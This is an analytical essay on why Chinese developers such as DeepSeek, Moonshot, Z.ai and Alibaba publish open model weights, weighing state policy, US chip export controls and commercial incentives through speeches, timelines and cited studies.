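Many reports focused on the first observation. Quartz (2026) wrote that Xi had framed China as the leading advocate of open-source AI, and the Wall Street Journal and other newspapers took the speech as an endorsement of open-source models. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 the day before, which encouraged this reading. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) quotes Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, who also concluded that China intends to compete with the United States by supporting open models.

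Webster replied that people were giving one line of the speech too much weight. The demand for security came immediately after it, and Chinese leaders have paired the two for years. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. The slogan comes from the 2017 plan, whose drafters could not have been thinking of today's language models. Webster's view is that Beijing embraces open models, gives security equal weight and has not yet decided how to balance them.

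*Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a reply in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that the slogan 开源开放 ("open source and openness") covers almost any sharing of AI resources. Chinese state media used it for cloud computing and datasets before ChatGPT, and the state news agency Xinhua used it for AI chip design in March 2026. Beijing could therefore withdraw its open models and still use the slogan. A statement by the chair of the conference's high-level meeting supports this view. In it, the chair calls an open-source ecosystem an important path to inclusive development, but also tells governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property.

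The Strategist is less convincing when it says that Chinese does not distinguish open source from open weights. Cheung and Wang cite a June 2026 article by two Chinese scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, whose title translates as "From Open-Source Code to Open Weights". A Chinese speechwriter who wanted to promise open weights could therefore have used the specific term. The choice of the older, vaguer phrase suggests, but doesn't prove, that Xi's office did not want to make that promise. But an audience that had just heard about Kimi K3 would naturally have thought of models, and Webster accepts that the phrase now refers to open weights, among other things.

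Writing for DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought Xi had shown that China was not ready to give up open source. She also expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. These views are compatible, because Xi's speech is good evidence only that the leadership was content in July 2026 with the releases it had seen. It gives little reason to think the leadership would let companies publish even dangerous models.

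### Did policy lead or follow?

If the state had led, companies should have opened their models after officials asked them to. The dates fit this only in part.

| Date | Official step | Company decision |
|---|---|---|
| Jul 2017 | "Open-Source and Open" becomes a basic principle | |
| Jun 2020 | OpenAtom Foundation starts work | |
| 2021 | 14th Five-Year Plan backs open-source communities | |
| Aug 2022 | | Z.ai's team releases GLM-130B |
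| Aug 2023 | Rules on public AI services take effect | Alibaba releases Qwen-7B |
| Jan 2024 | | Z.ai launches GLM-4 as a closed model |
| Jan 2025 | | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| Jul 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Moonshot and Z.ai publish their best models |
| Aug 2025 | "AI+" opinions back open models by name | |
| Mar 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | |
| Apr 2026 | | Alibaba opens a small Qwen3.6 and keeps the strongest closed |
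| Jul 2026 | Xi's speech | Alibaba promises open weights for Qwen3.8; Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 |

The Chinese government supported open source in general before the companies chose to release open-weight models, and before the American chip controls of October 2022. Its support created institutions and a favourable climate, which must have made the companies' choice easier. But seven years after the slogan appeared, Z.ai still kept its flagship model closed, and Moonshot's founder dismissed the idea of open-sourcing a leading model.

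Z.ai changed its mind about open-sourcing because of a competitor, DeepSeek, which had received little or no direct state support. In an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang, Z.ai's product director, Li Zixuan, said the company's leaders had learned from DeepSeek's R1 that a developer could become famous by open-sourcing a model and still earn money from an API. "You need to expand the cake first" before taking a bite, Li explained.

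Official enthusiasm for open models grew after R1. Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, praised DeepSeek's openness in February 2025 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. In March, researchers mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences recommended that the country build an open-source ecosystem for AI. Their paper, *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), begins its case with the spread of DeepSeek's models. The "AI+" opinions followed in August. The policy on open models therefore looks like a response to companies' existing success, although some of the drafting may have begun earlier.

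The companies' later behaviour also counts against the idea that the state directs them. After the opinions appeared, ByteDance kept Doubao closed and Alibaba kept its strongest models behind an API, and neither seems to have suffered. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press accounts of a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release the weights in full and management cared more about revenue from the API. In May, technicians at Moonshot told The Strategist about a similar split between researchers who liked open source and a marketing team that wanted the income from a closed model. In both accounts, the two sides argued about money and research, with no mention of what Beijing wanted.

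Alibaba's next decision may be an exception. On 19 July 2026, two days after Xi's speech, it announced that it would open Qwen3.8, and The Strategist describes the speech as the likely reason. That is plausible, since a large company that answers to many regulators has reason to respond to a signal from Xi. But Alibaba was also responding to a rival, which had released Kimi K3 three days earlier. Two days is also a short time to reverse a policy on its most valuable model, unless managers had already been considering it.

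Most plausibly, the state set a general direction early, companies made the decisive choices about their models, and officials then adopted the result as policy. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has described it similarly, saying that the government sets the stage and the market operates on it. The state could have blocked open releases at any point, so its decision not to has probably mattered more than its encouragement.

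### Reasons that *Qiushi* and Chinese scholars give

*Qiushi* has published several defences of open source, which China Policy has collected. They are meant to win support inside the system and may leave out some of the leadership's reasons, but they show which reasons the party is willing to give publicly.

One reason to encourage open source is that it saves effort. Gao's article attributes DeepSeek's popularity to its openness, which let developers adapt its models for special purposes without paying the full cost of training. A report that *Qiushi*'s economics editors wrote with a research institute in May 2026 applied the same argument to the whole country, describing open source as a way to "concentrate collective force" by spreading costs among many participants and raising their total output. The race-first reading relies on a similar mechanism. But a government would want that saving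 for any technology it considered important, even one it didn't want to push to the limit.

Another reason is technological independence. In 2019, the science journalist Zhao Guangli warned in *Qiushi* that the two dominant software frameworks for building AI belonged to Google and Meta. Gou Husheng, who chairs a state-owned engineering consultancy, developed the argument in September 2025. He argued that China must master core technologies itself or openness will turn into dependence, but that a country that closes its doors becomes a "technology island". Gou credits Chinese open models with breaking an American monopoly on closed ones. He also warns against both stopping abruptly out of fear and advancing at full speed.

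The legal scholars Zhang and Xu, in the article that Cheung and Wang cite, extend the point from countries to users. They observe that an organisation using a foreign closed model sends its data abroad and can lose the service at any time. A Chinese closed model keeps the data in the country, but its owner can still cut the user off. Only an organisation that holds the weights avoids that risk, and it can also run the model offline on classified material. This helps explain why a security-minded state might like open weights, but the state could get the same benefits by having companies give the weights privately to Chinese ministries and banks. Publishing them worldwide requires some further reason, such as influence abroad.

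In *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径*, a commentary on Xi's speech, Fudan University scholar Jiang (2026) makes that outward-looking case. Jiang presents open source code and wider sharing of technology as ways to release AI's potential, and says a few countries should not monopolise it. Like Xi, Jiang gives security equal weight.

None of these writers presents openness as a route to superintelligence.

### What the "AI+" programme implies about superintelligence

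The "AI+" programme is mainly meant to get AI used. The State Council wants the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its opinions on the programme cover six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. They discuss specific uses such as crop breeding, elder care and municipal services, but never mention AGI.

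Open weights suit such a programme because a factory or hospital can adapt a model to its own records without negotiating with the developer. This gives the government a reason to favour open models even if it does not expect superintelligence, which most of the uses the State Council lists do not require.

Still, the government can want both AI in every factory and the most powerful AI in the world. In the opinions, the cabinet also asked for faster progress on very large computing clusters and for support for basic theory and new model designs. The 15th Five-Year Plan goes further. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing for DigiChina, points out that the government now intends to "explore" the development of AGI, along with building ultra-large clusters. In the same collection, Johanna Costigan describes official signals on AGI as sparse but real.

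Observers even disagree about the new plan's tone on AI. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found it "remarkably subdued". Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and noticed military metaphors and talk of fierce international competition. Before the plan was adopted, Arcesati wrote in *China’s next five-year bet on AI* that she expected planners to bet heavily on robots and other AI systems. These observers probably disagree because they were looking for different things. The plan shows great ambition for AI in the economy but contains little about a sudden leap in intelligence that would change everything.

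The lack of any mention of superintelligence in these documents is limited evidence of the government's intentions. Five-year plans and cabinet opinions are instructions to thousands of officials, few of whom could do anything about superintelligence, and a government with a secret frontier project would not need to announce it there. Both documents emphasize the use of AI, but neither limits how powerful a model Chinese companies may build. The public targets the leadership has set itself are for how widely people use AI.

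## Do chip shortages explain why the weights are published?

Chinese officials mostly endorsed what companies had already chosen to do, so the companies' own circumstances probably explain why they published their weights. One obvious possible reason is a shortage of chips. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Scientific American that Chinese laboratories "talk about it all the time". US export controls clearly made chips scarcer in China, but it is harder to establish whether the scarcity made companies publish.

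### How a shortage could lead a company to publish

A company that has just finished a model must decide how to divide its chips. Some go to inference, which brings in money and keeps users loyal. The rest go to training the next model and to the many small experiments that come before a big training run.

Inference for a large model takes a surprising amount of hardware. Stored in a compact format, at 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up

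2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

A model's weights need to fit in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has 96 gigabytes. At an estimated 1,400 gigabytes, one copy of K3 needs 15 of these chips just to hold the weights (1,400 ÷ 96 ≈ 14.6). The files on Hugging Face are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, and would need 17. The chips also need spare memory to keep track of each conversation.

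One copy of a model can serve many people at once, but not an unlimited number. Suppose a copy occupies 20 chips and handles 200 requests at a time. A service with 100,000 simultaneous requests then needs 500 copies, or 10,000 chips. If the company owns 20,000 chips, only half are left for training, and a training run that would have taken 100 days on all 20,000 takes 200.

A developer that is short of chips can publish its weights so that other businesses run the model on their own chips. Sending customers elsewhere would normally lose a company money, but one that has run out of chips is already turning customers away, so it loses nothing when somebody else serves them. The core of the export-control reading is that publishing therefore loses a developer the least money where the shortage is worst. Chan calls the result an "amplifying effect", since the developer benefits from data centres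 that other people paid for.

Foreign hosts can also buy chips that Chinese companies can't. Eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, with 288 gigabytes each, have more than enough memory for one copy of K3. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a late-November rental price of $7.19 per chip per hour, so renting eight would cost about $500,000 a year, which many companies outside China can afford.

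Outsiders can contribute engineering as well as hardware. vLLM, a free program for running language models, uses memory efficiently enough to handle two to four times as many requests on the same chips, according to figures cited by Jin and colleagues. For a company short of inference chips, software like that helps as much as doubling its supply. A company can use vLLM without publishing its model, but publishing gives outside engineers a reason to test the model, find its faults and adapt their software to it.

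Outsiders also tune the models. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official open models from the United States and China with 1,792 versions that other people had derived from them. In every size class, the best derived models repeatedly matched or beat the originals, though picking the best of so many attempts makes them look somewhat better than they are. The advantage was largest for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and shrank as the models grew. Very few outsiders could afford to retrain a model the size of K3, so free tuning is probably a weak reason for publishing the largest models.

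### Moonshot in July 2026

Moonshot is the best example for the argument that export controls explain why the weights are published. It unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on 19 July. According to Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*, the company said that requests over 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and nearly reached the limit of its capacity. Moonshot promised to reserve its available computing for existing subscribers and to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added more. It published the weights eight days after the pause.

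Moonshot had already decided to publish K3's weights when the rush began, so the pause can't have caused the decision. In a WeChat post two days before the pause, it already described K3 as the world's largest open-source model, and it had published K2 a year earlier. Moonshot may have expected to run short of chips and planned for it, which would still fit the export-control explanation, but the dates don't show that it did.

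Companies that face no chip ban also run out of capacity. OpenAI paused new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions in November 2023 after a surge in demand, but it did not respond by publishing GPT-4's weights. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) connects Moonshot's pause with China's wider difficulties over AI chips. That is reasonable, because an American company with the same number of users could have bought or rented more of the best hardware. But a shortage is evidently not enough to make a company publish its weights.

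It is also unclear how much publishing the weights eased Moonshot's chip shortage. Moonshot had turned away consumers who wanted to subscribe to its app, and hardly any of them could run K3 themselves. Outside hosts mostly serve software developers, who use the model through an API. When developers switch to these hosts from Moonshot's own API, they free some of its chips for consumers. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign an agreement first, which probably slowed this relief further.

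Two days after the weights came out, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot still wanted more of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, despite the US restrictions, to build a model significantly larger than K3. Outside hosts don't meet that need, because no one else will train Moonshot's next model for it.

### What Liang Wenfeng has said

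DeepSeek's founder, Liang, has talked about both chips and openness, but he rarely presents one as the reason for the other. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates in full an interview he gave in July 2024. Asked about raising money, he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times the computing power of the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their model design and training were about half as efficient, and so was their use of data.

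The interviewer asked about openness at other points, and Liang didn't mention the chip bans in his answers. Asked how DeepSeek would protect inventions it gave away, he said that secrecy protects a company only for a while, as OpenAI's rivals had shown, and that DeepSeek's real protection was its team's know-how. He thought the company lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers felt a sense of accomplishment when others built on their work. He ruled out switching to closed models later because he thought a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

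Liang's idea of an ecosystem included chips. He attributed Nvidia's lead to a Western community of companies and researchers who can see the next generation of technology coming, and said many Chinese chip projects struggle because they lack such a community. If open models help to build one, the chip shortage does give DeepSeek a reason to publish its weights, but that reason is long-term and different from needing other companies to serve its current users.

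Liang returned to the subject in May 2026, at a closed meeting with investors. A transcript leaked in July. Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) reproduces it with a warning that speech-recognition software produced the text, that it does not distinguish between speakers, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. However, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), a newspaper digest of the meeting, reported that one of DeepSeek's institutional investors vouched for the contents. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Liang was reportedly so furious about the leak that he paused a funding round, which would suggest that the transcript is not a forgery.

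In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek has computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American companies have. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek another 16,000 of its Ascend 950 processors. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said that larger Chinese internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could obtain some chips that the US rules forbid. The controls therefore limit DeepSeek's access to chips but do not completely block the forbidden ones.

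Liang's remarks to investors suggest that DeepSeek did not publish its weights to gain the use of other people's chips, because a developer that depended on outside hosts would leave them a profit margin. DeepSeek sets its API prices so that the machines pay for themselves in ten months. Liang equated this with earning about six times their cost, which would be right if the machines lasted five years. He explained that a company that wanted a hundredfold return would lose customers to hosts content with twentyfold, but that an independent host can't make a profit at DeepSeek's prices.

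DeepSeek has still had trouble serving everybody. It set a high price for V4 because it feared too much demand, and later cut the price to a quarter, according to 凤凰网财经's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026). *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) described Chinese reports that DeepSeek was rationing again in November 2026, imposing daily caps on non-paying users and cutting off their long conversations to save computing power. V4's weights had been public since April, but people who use a free chatbot are unlikely to move to a host that charges, so publishing them had presumably done little to reduce this part of the load.

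Liang says even DeepSeek's strongest models will be open, because he sees no advantage in closing them. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) quotes him as worrying only that other people won't manage to get the models running. He also told the investors that DeepSeek had always intended to be open, whereas Z.ai's openness felt forced. Founders like to describe their choices as matters of principle, and his remark doesn't establish what forced Z.ai's openness. But Liang has given much the same answer to journalists and potential investors for two years, so he would probably keep publishing the weights if the chip controls disappeared.

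### Do the releases follow the controls?

If companies publish weights because chips are scarce, they should become more open after export controls tighten and less open after the controls loosen, with a delay of a few months while their plans change. The table lists the main changes in chip supply alongside the releases.

| Date | Change in Chinese companies' access to chips | Releases around that time |
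|---|---|---|
| Before Oct 2022 | No general US limit on AI chips | Z.ai's team publishes GLM-130B in August 2022 |
| Oct 2022 | US restricts the most powerful chips; Nvidia sells the weaker H800 instead | Alibaba publishes Qwen-7B ten months later |
| Oct 2023 | US extends the limits to the H800; Nvidia designs the H20 | Z.ai launches GLM-4 closed; Moonshot keeps Kimi closed; DeepSeek publishes V2 in May 2024 |
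| Dec 2024 | US tightens its rules on chips and chipmaking equipment | DeepSeek publishes V3 and R1 |
| Apr 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20 | Moonshot and Z.ai publish their best models three months later |
| Jul 2025 | US says it will license H20 sales again | The same releases |
| Dec 2025 | US says it will allow sales of the stronger H200; Beijing then limits imports | Z.ai publishes GLM-5 in February 2026, DeepSeek V4 in April |
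| Nov 2026 | US requires licences for large-scale remote use of advanced chips | Moonshot publishes K3.1 Pro two weeks earlier |

GLM-130B was released two months before the export controls, so a chip shortage was not necessary for a Chinese group to publish its weights. This is weak evidence against the export-control explanation, because a research team whose model has very few users does not need outside hosts, and its reasons for publishing may not apply to a company with millions of customers.

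Chip shortages are a weaker explanation for the months after October 2023. Washington had just blocked sales of the H800 to China, yet Z.ai and Moonshot kept their best models closed, whether or not they were responding to the controls. Nvidia's H20 partly explains this. It is slow at the arithmetic that training requires, but it has plenty of fast memory, which suits inference, and Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence until April 2025. For those eighteen months the controls therefore limited training more than inference, and publishing weights does not relieve a shortage of training chips.

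Supporters of the export-control explanation can answer that a shortage depends on demand as well as supply. Most Chinese start-ups had few heavy users in early 2024. Reasoning models such as R1 then raised demand, because they use far more computing to write out long chains of working before each answer. On this account, inference capacity became a serious problem only in 2025, which fits the timing of the Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 releases that July, three months after the United States restricted exports of the H20.

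Chip shortages are a reasonable explanation, but the timing of those releases can't confirm it. Washington announced that same month that it would allow H20 sales again, and DeepSeek's success, which changed minds at Z.ai, also came shortly before the releases.

The H200 could have provided a better test of whether export controls explain the open releases. If Chinese companies had bought large numbers of the chips in 2026 and then closed their models, that explanation would look strong. But Beijing limited the imports, so the companies probably never had enough H200s to test it.

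The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may be more informative. It requires licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips. Until then Chinese companies could use Nvidia's best processors abroad without importing them. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects to go a year or more between major releases instead of six months.

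That estimate suggests how much Moonshot relies on foreign data centres. If the interval depended only on computing power, a doubling would mean that about half of Moonshot's computing power is abroad. But some of the work, such as preparing data and thinking of new designs, takes time however many chips the company has. For the whole interval to double, the chip-dependent part would have to more than double, which implies that more than half of the computing power is abroad.

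Chips are not the only bottleneck. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but delayed it. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. These constraints affect how quickly Chinese companies can build models, so they may publish fewer large ones in 2027 simply because they have finished fewer.

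The rule could make Chinese companies more willing to publish the models they do finish. Lim and The Business Times describe it as covering computing power that data centres supply to Chinese companies. A data centre in Malaysia that can't rent its chips to Moonshot could presumably still download Moonshot's weights and sell the model's answers to its own customers. If the export-control explanation is right, Chinese companies should keep publishing weights in 2027 and perhaps ease their terms for foreign hosts. The explanation will be hard to defend if they start to close their best models while chips are still this scarce.

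### Does the GitHub study show cause?

The fullest statistical evidence for a link comes from Jin and colleagues. They argue that the controls made access to leading chips and closed foreign models more expensive and less certain, so models that people can keep and adapt became more valuable in China as insurance. If they are right, Chinese programmers' interest in open models should rise whenever Washington tightens the controls.

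To test this, the researchers chose four dates: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted how often people on GitHub, a site for sharing software, forked each project in the weeks around each date, and measured the change from the week before. They made the same comparison for software unrelated to language models, to account for any general rise in Chinese activity. The gap between the China-associated group and the American one was 0.131 forks per project per week, or about one extra fork a week for every eight projects.

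One reason for caution is that Jin and colleagues inferred each user's country from the time of day, counting activity up to hour 17 as China-associated and anything later as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, in which those hours run from eight in the morning to two the next morning in Beijing. They also cover the whole European working day and the morning in New York, so the "Chinese" group must contain many Germans and Indians. Such errors usually make a difference between two groups look smaller rather than create a false one.

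A bigger problem is that DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, so Chinese programmers may have been copying language-model projects because an exciting Chinese model had just come out. Comparing them with people who copy other software doesn't remove that possibility. Also, far fewer people anywhere were working with language models before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and two of the four dates fall before then.

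Jin and colleagues also found that, after the 2022 export controls, China pulled ahead of the United States in papers on getting more from limited hardware, for instance by compressing models. A shortage should produce that result. But they compared the number of papers, and Chinese AI output was growing faster overall, so the gap would have widened even if Chinese researchers had devoted the same share of their work to efficiency as before.

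The study is reasonable evidence that Chinese interest in open models rose around the time of the controls, but weaker evidence that the controls caused the rise. It can't show that the controls caused anyone to publish, because forks record only the use of models. Jin and colleagues are mostly careful about this, and write that the patterns are "associated with" containment or "consistent with" their argument. Stronger evidence of causation would require comparing companies that lost access to chips with similar companies that did not, but only a handful of Chinese companies build models this large, and the controls reached all of them at once.

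### Why give the weights to everyone?

Companies can choose to publish their models' weights without facing a chip shortage. Meta released Llama in 2023, when it was one of Nvidia's biggest customers and no government restricted its chip purchases. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of smaller models, while keeping their best ones closed.

Meta's example counts against the view that export controls explain why Chinese companies publish their weights. For a time Meta published its best models, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, and it was also behind the leader, but it had plenty of chips. A shortage could still be the reason in China, since companies in different positions can do the same thing for different reasons. Alibaba and ByteDance have been slower to open their best models, but that doesn't settle the question. They have both more chips and more paying customers than the start-ups,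 and either could explain the delay.

A company that wants more inference capacity can license its model privately to a few large hosts. Anthropic does this with Claude, which customers can use through Amazon's and Google's clouds while the weights stay secret. Anthropic gets to use their data centres and receives a share of the revenue, and it can still correct or withdraw the model. DeepSeek and Z.ai give up both that revenue and that control by releasing their best models under the MIT licence.

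A Chinese start-up may have good reasons not to copy Anthropic. It may not trust a foreign host to keep the weights secret. It may be too small to negotiate good terms with Amazon, and an American cloud company may not want a contract with a Chinese supplier when it could download the weights instead. Publishing makes the weights available to every possible host at once, without contract negotiations. Most of these reasons come from being small, Chinese and little known abroad, and they would still apply if the company had all the chips it wanted.

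Moonshot's terms for K3 are closer to those a company would choose if a chip shortage were its only reason to publish, because other companies supply the chips and Moonshot can ask for part of the proceeds. The shortage probably influenced Moonshot more than DeepSeek, whose founder sets prices too low for outside hosts to compete and says he would publish anyway. But Moonshot asks nothing of companies that run K3 for their own staff, and some of them might otherwise have bought access once Moonshot had the capacity to serve them.

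## Do business aims and influence abroad explain the releases better?

Apart from chip shortages, Chinese developers have business reasons for publishing model weights. These reasons apply mostly to companies that are not in the lead. The Chinese state has its own reasons to want foreigners to use Chinese models.

### What a trailing company gains

The company with the best model can charge for access because nobody else sells anything as good. A company six months behind has to charge less, and if it is Chinese, many foreign customers won't send it their data at any price. Such a company therefore gives up little revenue by publishing its weights. Kotasthane and colleagues quote Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI, as saying that Chinese companies "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share".

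In return the company gets users, some of whom will pay for a hosted version or for help. In August 2025, soon after Moonshot published Kimi K2, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said openness was a mixture of belief and market tactic. He thought publishing brought customers, such as a start-up that might train K2 into an agent for legal work, but he didn't think it improved the base model.

Popular free models also attract staff and investors. Luong cites MiniMax, whose Hong Kong listing raised $619 million. Its shares doubled on the first day, though investors may have wanted a stake in any Chinese AI company.

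Publishing a model's weights can also push down the price rivals charge. Any data centre can then sell the model's answers, and competition between hosts drives the price towards the cost of running it. The owner of a slightly better closed model then has to justify a much higher price. In January 2026, according to Luong, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although Artificial Analysis gave both the same score.

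Companies that sell something people need alongside the model probably gain the most. A business that downloads Qwen for free still needs chips to run it, and Alibaba rents them out. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that this is how the company benefits from open source. A start-up without a cloud business has to earn money from its own API or, like Moonshot, from other companies that want to host its model.

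### When publishing pays

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, worked out mathematically when a developer should publish. They treat AI as a contest in which each developer wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible, or as little behind. Publishing helps the developer, because outsiders fix faults, suggest improvements and become keener to work there. It also helps rivals, who can study and reuse the model. If everyone else stays closed, publishing pays when

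the developer's own gain > the best rival's position after publication − the best rival's position before it.

Suppose the leader is at 100 points and a follower at 80, and publishing a model gains the publisher 3 points. If the follower publishes, it moves to 83, and the leader learns enough from its model to reach 101, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 18. The follower would learn much more from the leader's model, say 10 points' worth. If the leader publishes, it moves to 103 and the follower to 90, so the gap shrinks to 13. Publishing therefore makes sense for the follower but not for the leader.

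The result depends on leaders learning little from those behind them, which isn't always true. Luong credits Chinese laboratories with technical advances that have since become standard across the industry. The model also leaves out competition among the followers. If a third company at 79 gained 6 points from the follower's weights, it would reach 85 and overtake the follower, but the model wouldn't count this as a loss because it includes only the distance to the leader. Being overtaken would matter to Moonshot and Z.ai, which compete for the same investors and customers.

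The result is also hard to use as evidence of commercial motives, because the prize in this contest is scientific progress and revenue isn't part of it. A company that cared only about reaching AGI first would publish under the same conditions as one that wanted to be famous.

Actual releases fit the general pattern. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish a new model for every 10 points by which it beat the best open one on a 100-point test. Habibi's theory fits China less well. It predicts that small companies will keep their models closed and charge for them, while fairly large ones will publish, because a better model improves their many other products. In China, start-ups have mostly published their best models, and the giants have mostly kept theirs closed. One possible reason is that the theory assumes a small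 company can sell access to a closed model, which Chinese start-ups have found difficult abroad.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate costs. They conclude that developers publish for the long run, because they learn from what others build and use it to improve their next model. However, they infer the long-run value partly by assuming that companies choose the most profitable degree of openness. They therefore attribute any openness that immediate revenue can't explain to expected future gain, even if the real reason was prestige, a shortage of chips or a founder's principles. Yang's view that publishing doesn't improve the base model also fits poorly with their explanation.

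### The Takshashila Institution's five explanations

Kotasthane and colleagues at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, offer five explanations for the releases. They reject a sixth, a shortage of inference chips, arguing that Chinese cloud providers have spare capacity. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rationing at Moonshot and DeepSeek.

The simplest explanation Kotasthane and colleagues give is that the models are cheap to make. DeepSeek reported that R1 cost $294,000 to train, though this covers only turning V3 into a reasoning model. Chinese developers save money by building on each other's published work and, according to American officials, by distilling American models. The White House's science and technology director accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. But Kotasthane and colleagues also cite an estimate that training a leading open-weight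 model in 2026 costs about $200 million. Even if the models were cheap to make, that wouldn't explain why companies give them away instead of selling them.

The evidence for national prestige is better, at least as a motive of the state. After R1 appeared, American technology stocks lost roughly $1 trillion in value. But most of the official enthusiasm for open models came after R1's success, so prestige better explains why Beijing has let the releases continue than why they began.

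Another explanation is that China releases open models to destroy the American laboratories' business. Cheap Chinese models do put pressure on American prices, but this is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition. Kotasthane and colleagues accept that the American companies can still charge high prices for their newest models. A Chinese company can also undercut them without publishing its weights. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens for its new closed flagship, half of what Moonshot asked for K3 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

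Kotasthane and colleagues also argue that China can absorb the losses. State-led investment in semiconductors has exceeded $150 billion since 2014, and provincial governments issue vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of the cost of computing for training. A price war among hundreds of models has made it hard for most developers to charge much. The House Homeland Security Committee likewise says that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing allow the developers to sustain heavy losses. This is good evidence that funding has been easy to find, but developers of closed models can get it too, and the $150 billion went to chips. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2026) warned in April that "the bill is coming due", after a year of cheering for open Chinese models.

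Their last explanation, that free models create demand for Chinese infrastructure, has the best financial evidence, though only for Alibaba. The company's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and its AI-related revenue more than doubled. Some of that growth must have come from paid access to Alibaba's closed models, which the totals don't separate from demand created by the free ones. Tsai has said that companies which only develop models struggle to make money from open source, so this explanation can't account for releases by DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Kotasthane and colleagues extend the argument to energy, since China dominates the manufacture of solar panels. That is much more speculative, because a company in Nairobi can run Qwen in an American data centre.

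### Do companies with more customers close more?

Companies that already have customers have generally kept more of their best models closed, which is what one would expect if publishing is mainly a way to win customers.

| Company | Large cloud or app business before its AI models? | Its best models |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Yes | Closed |
| Alibaba | Yes | Closed from January 2025, published in August 2026, closed again in November 2026 |
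| DeepSeek | No | Published |
| Moonshot | No | Closed until July 2025, then published |
| Z.ai | No | Closed in 2024, published from July 2025 |

ByteDance and Alibaba also have more chips than the start-ups, so the comparison supports the export-control reading as well. Alibaba's many open models still fit the pattern because most are small enough for a customer to run on a single machine, so Alibaba would earn little by selling access to them. It gives up much more revenue when it publishes a Max model.

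Changes within a company are more informative because they show what happened when one condition changed and others did not. American chip controls were in force both when Moonshot and Z.ai kept their best models closed and when they published them. The biggest change in between was competition from DeepSeek.

Alibaba's behaviour in 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes how Moonshot and Z.ai took turns leading the open-weight field while Alibaba kept its Max models closed. Alibaba then published Qwen3.8-Max, and Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, linked the decision to the market niche that DeepSeek had won through openness. Alibaba still planned to earn money from the model by taking a share of what large commercial users made from it, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for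 Next Qwen Model* (2026).

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model on 16 November, about three months after publishing those weights. The United States had not loosened its chip controls since then, so a better supply of chips is unlikely to explain the decision. Alibaba may have decided that it had regained developers' attention and could start charging again. It may also have worried about China's draft export rules of October, which made publication riskier for a company that answers to so many regulators.

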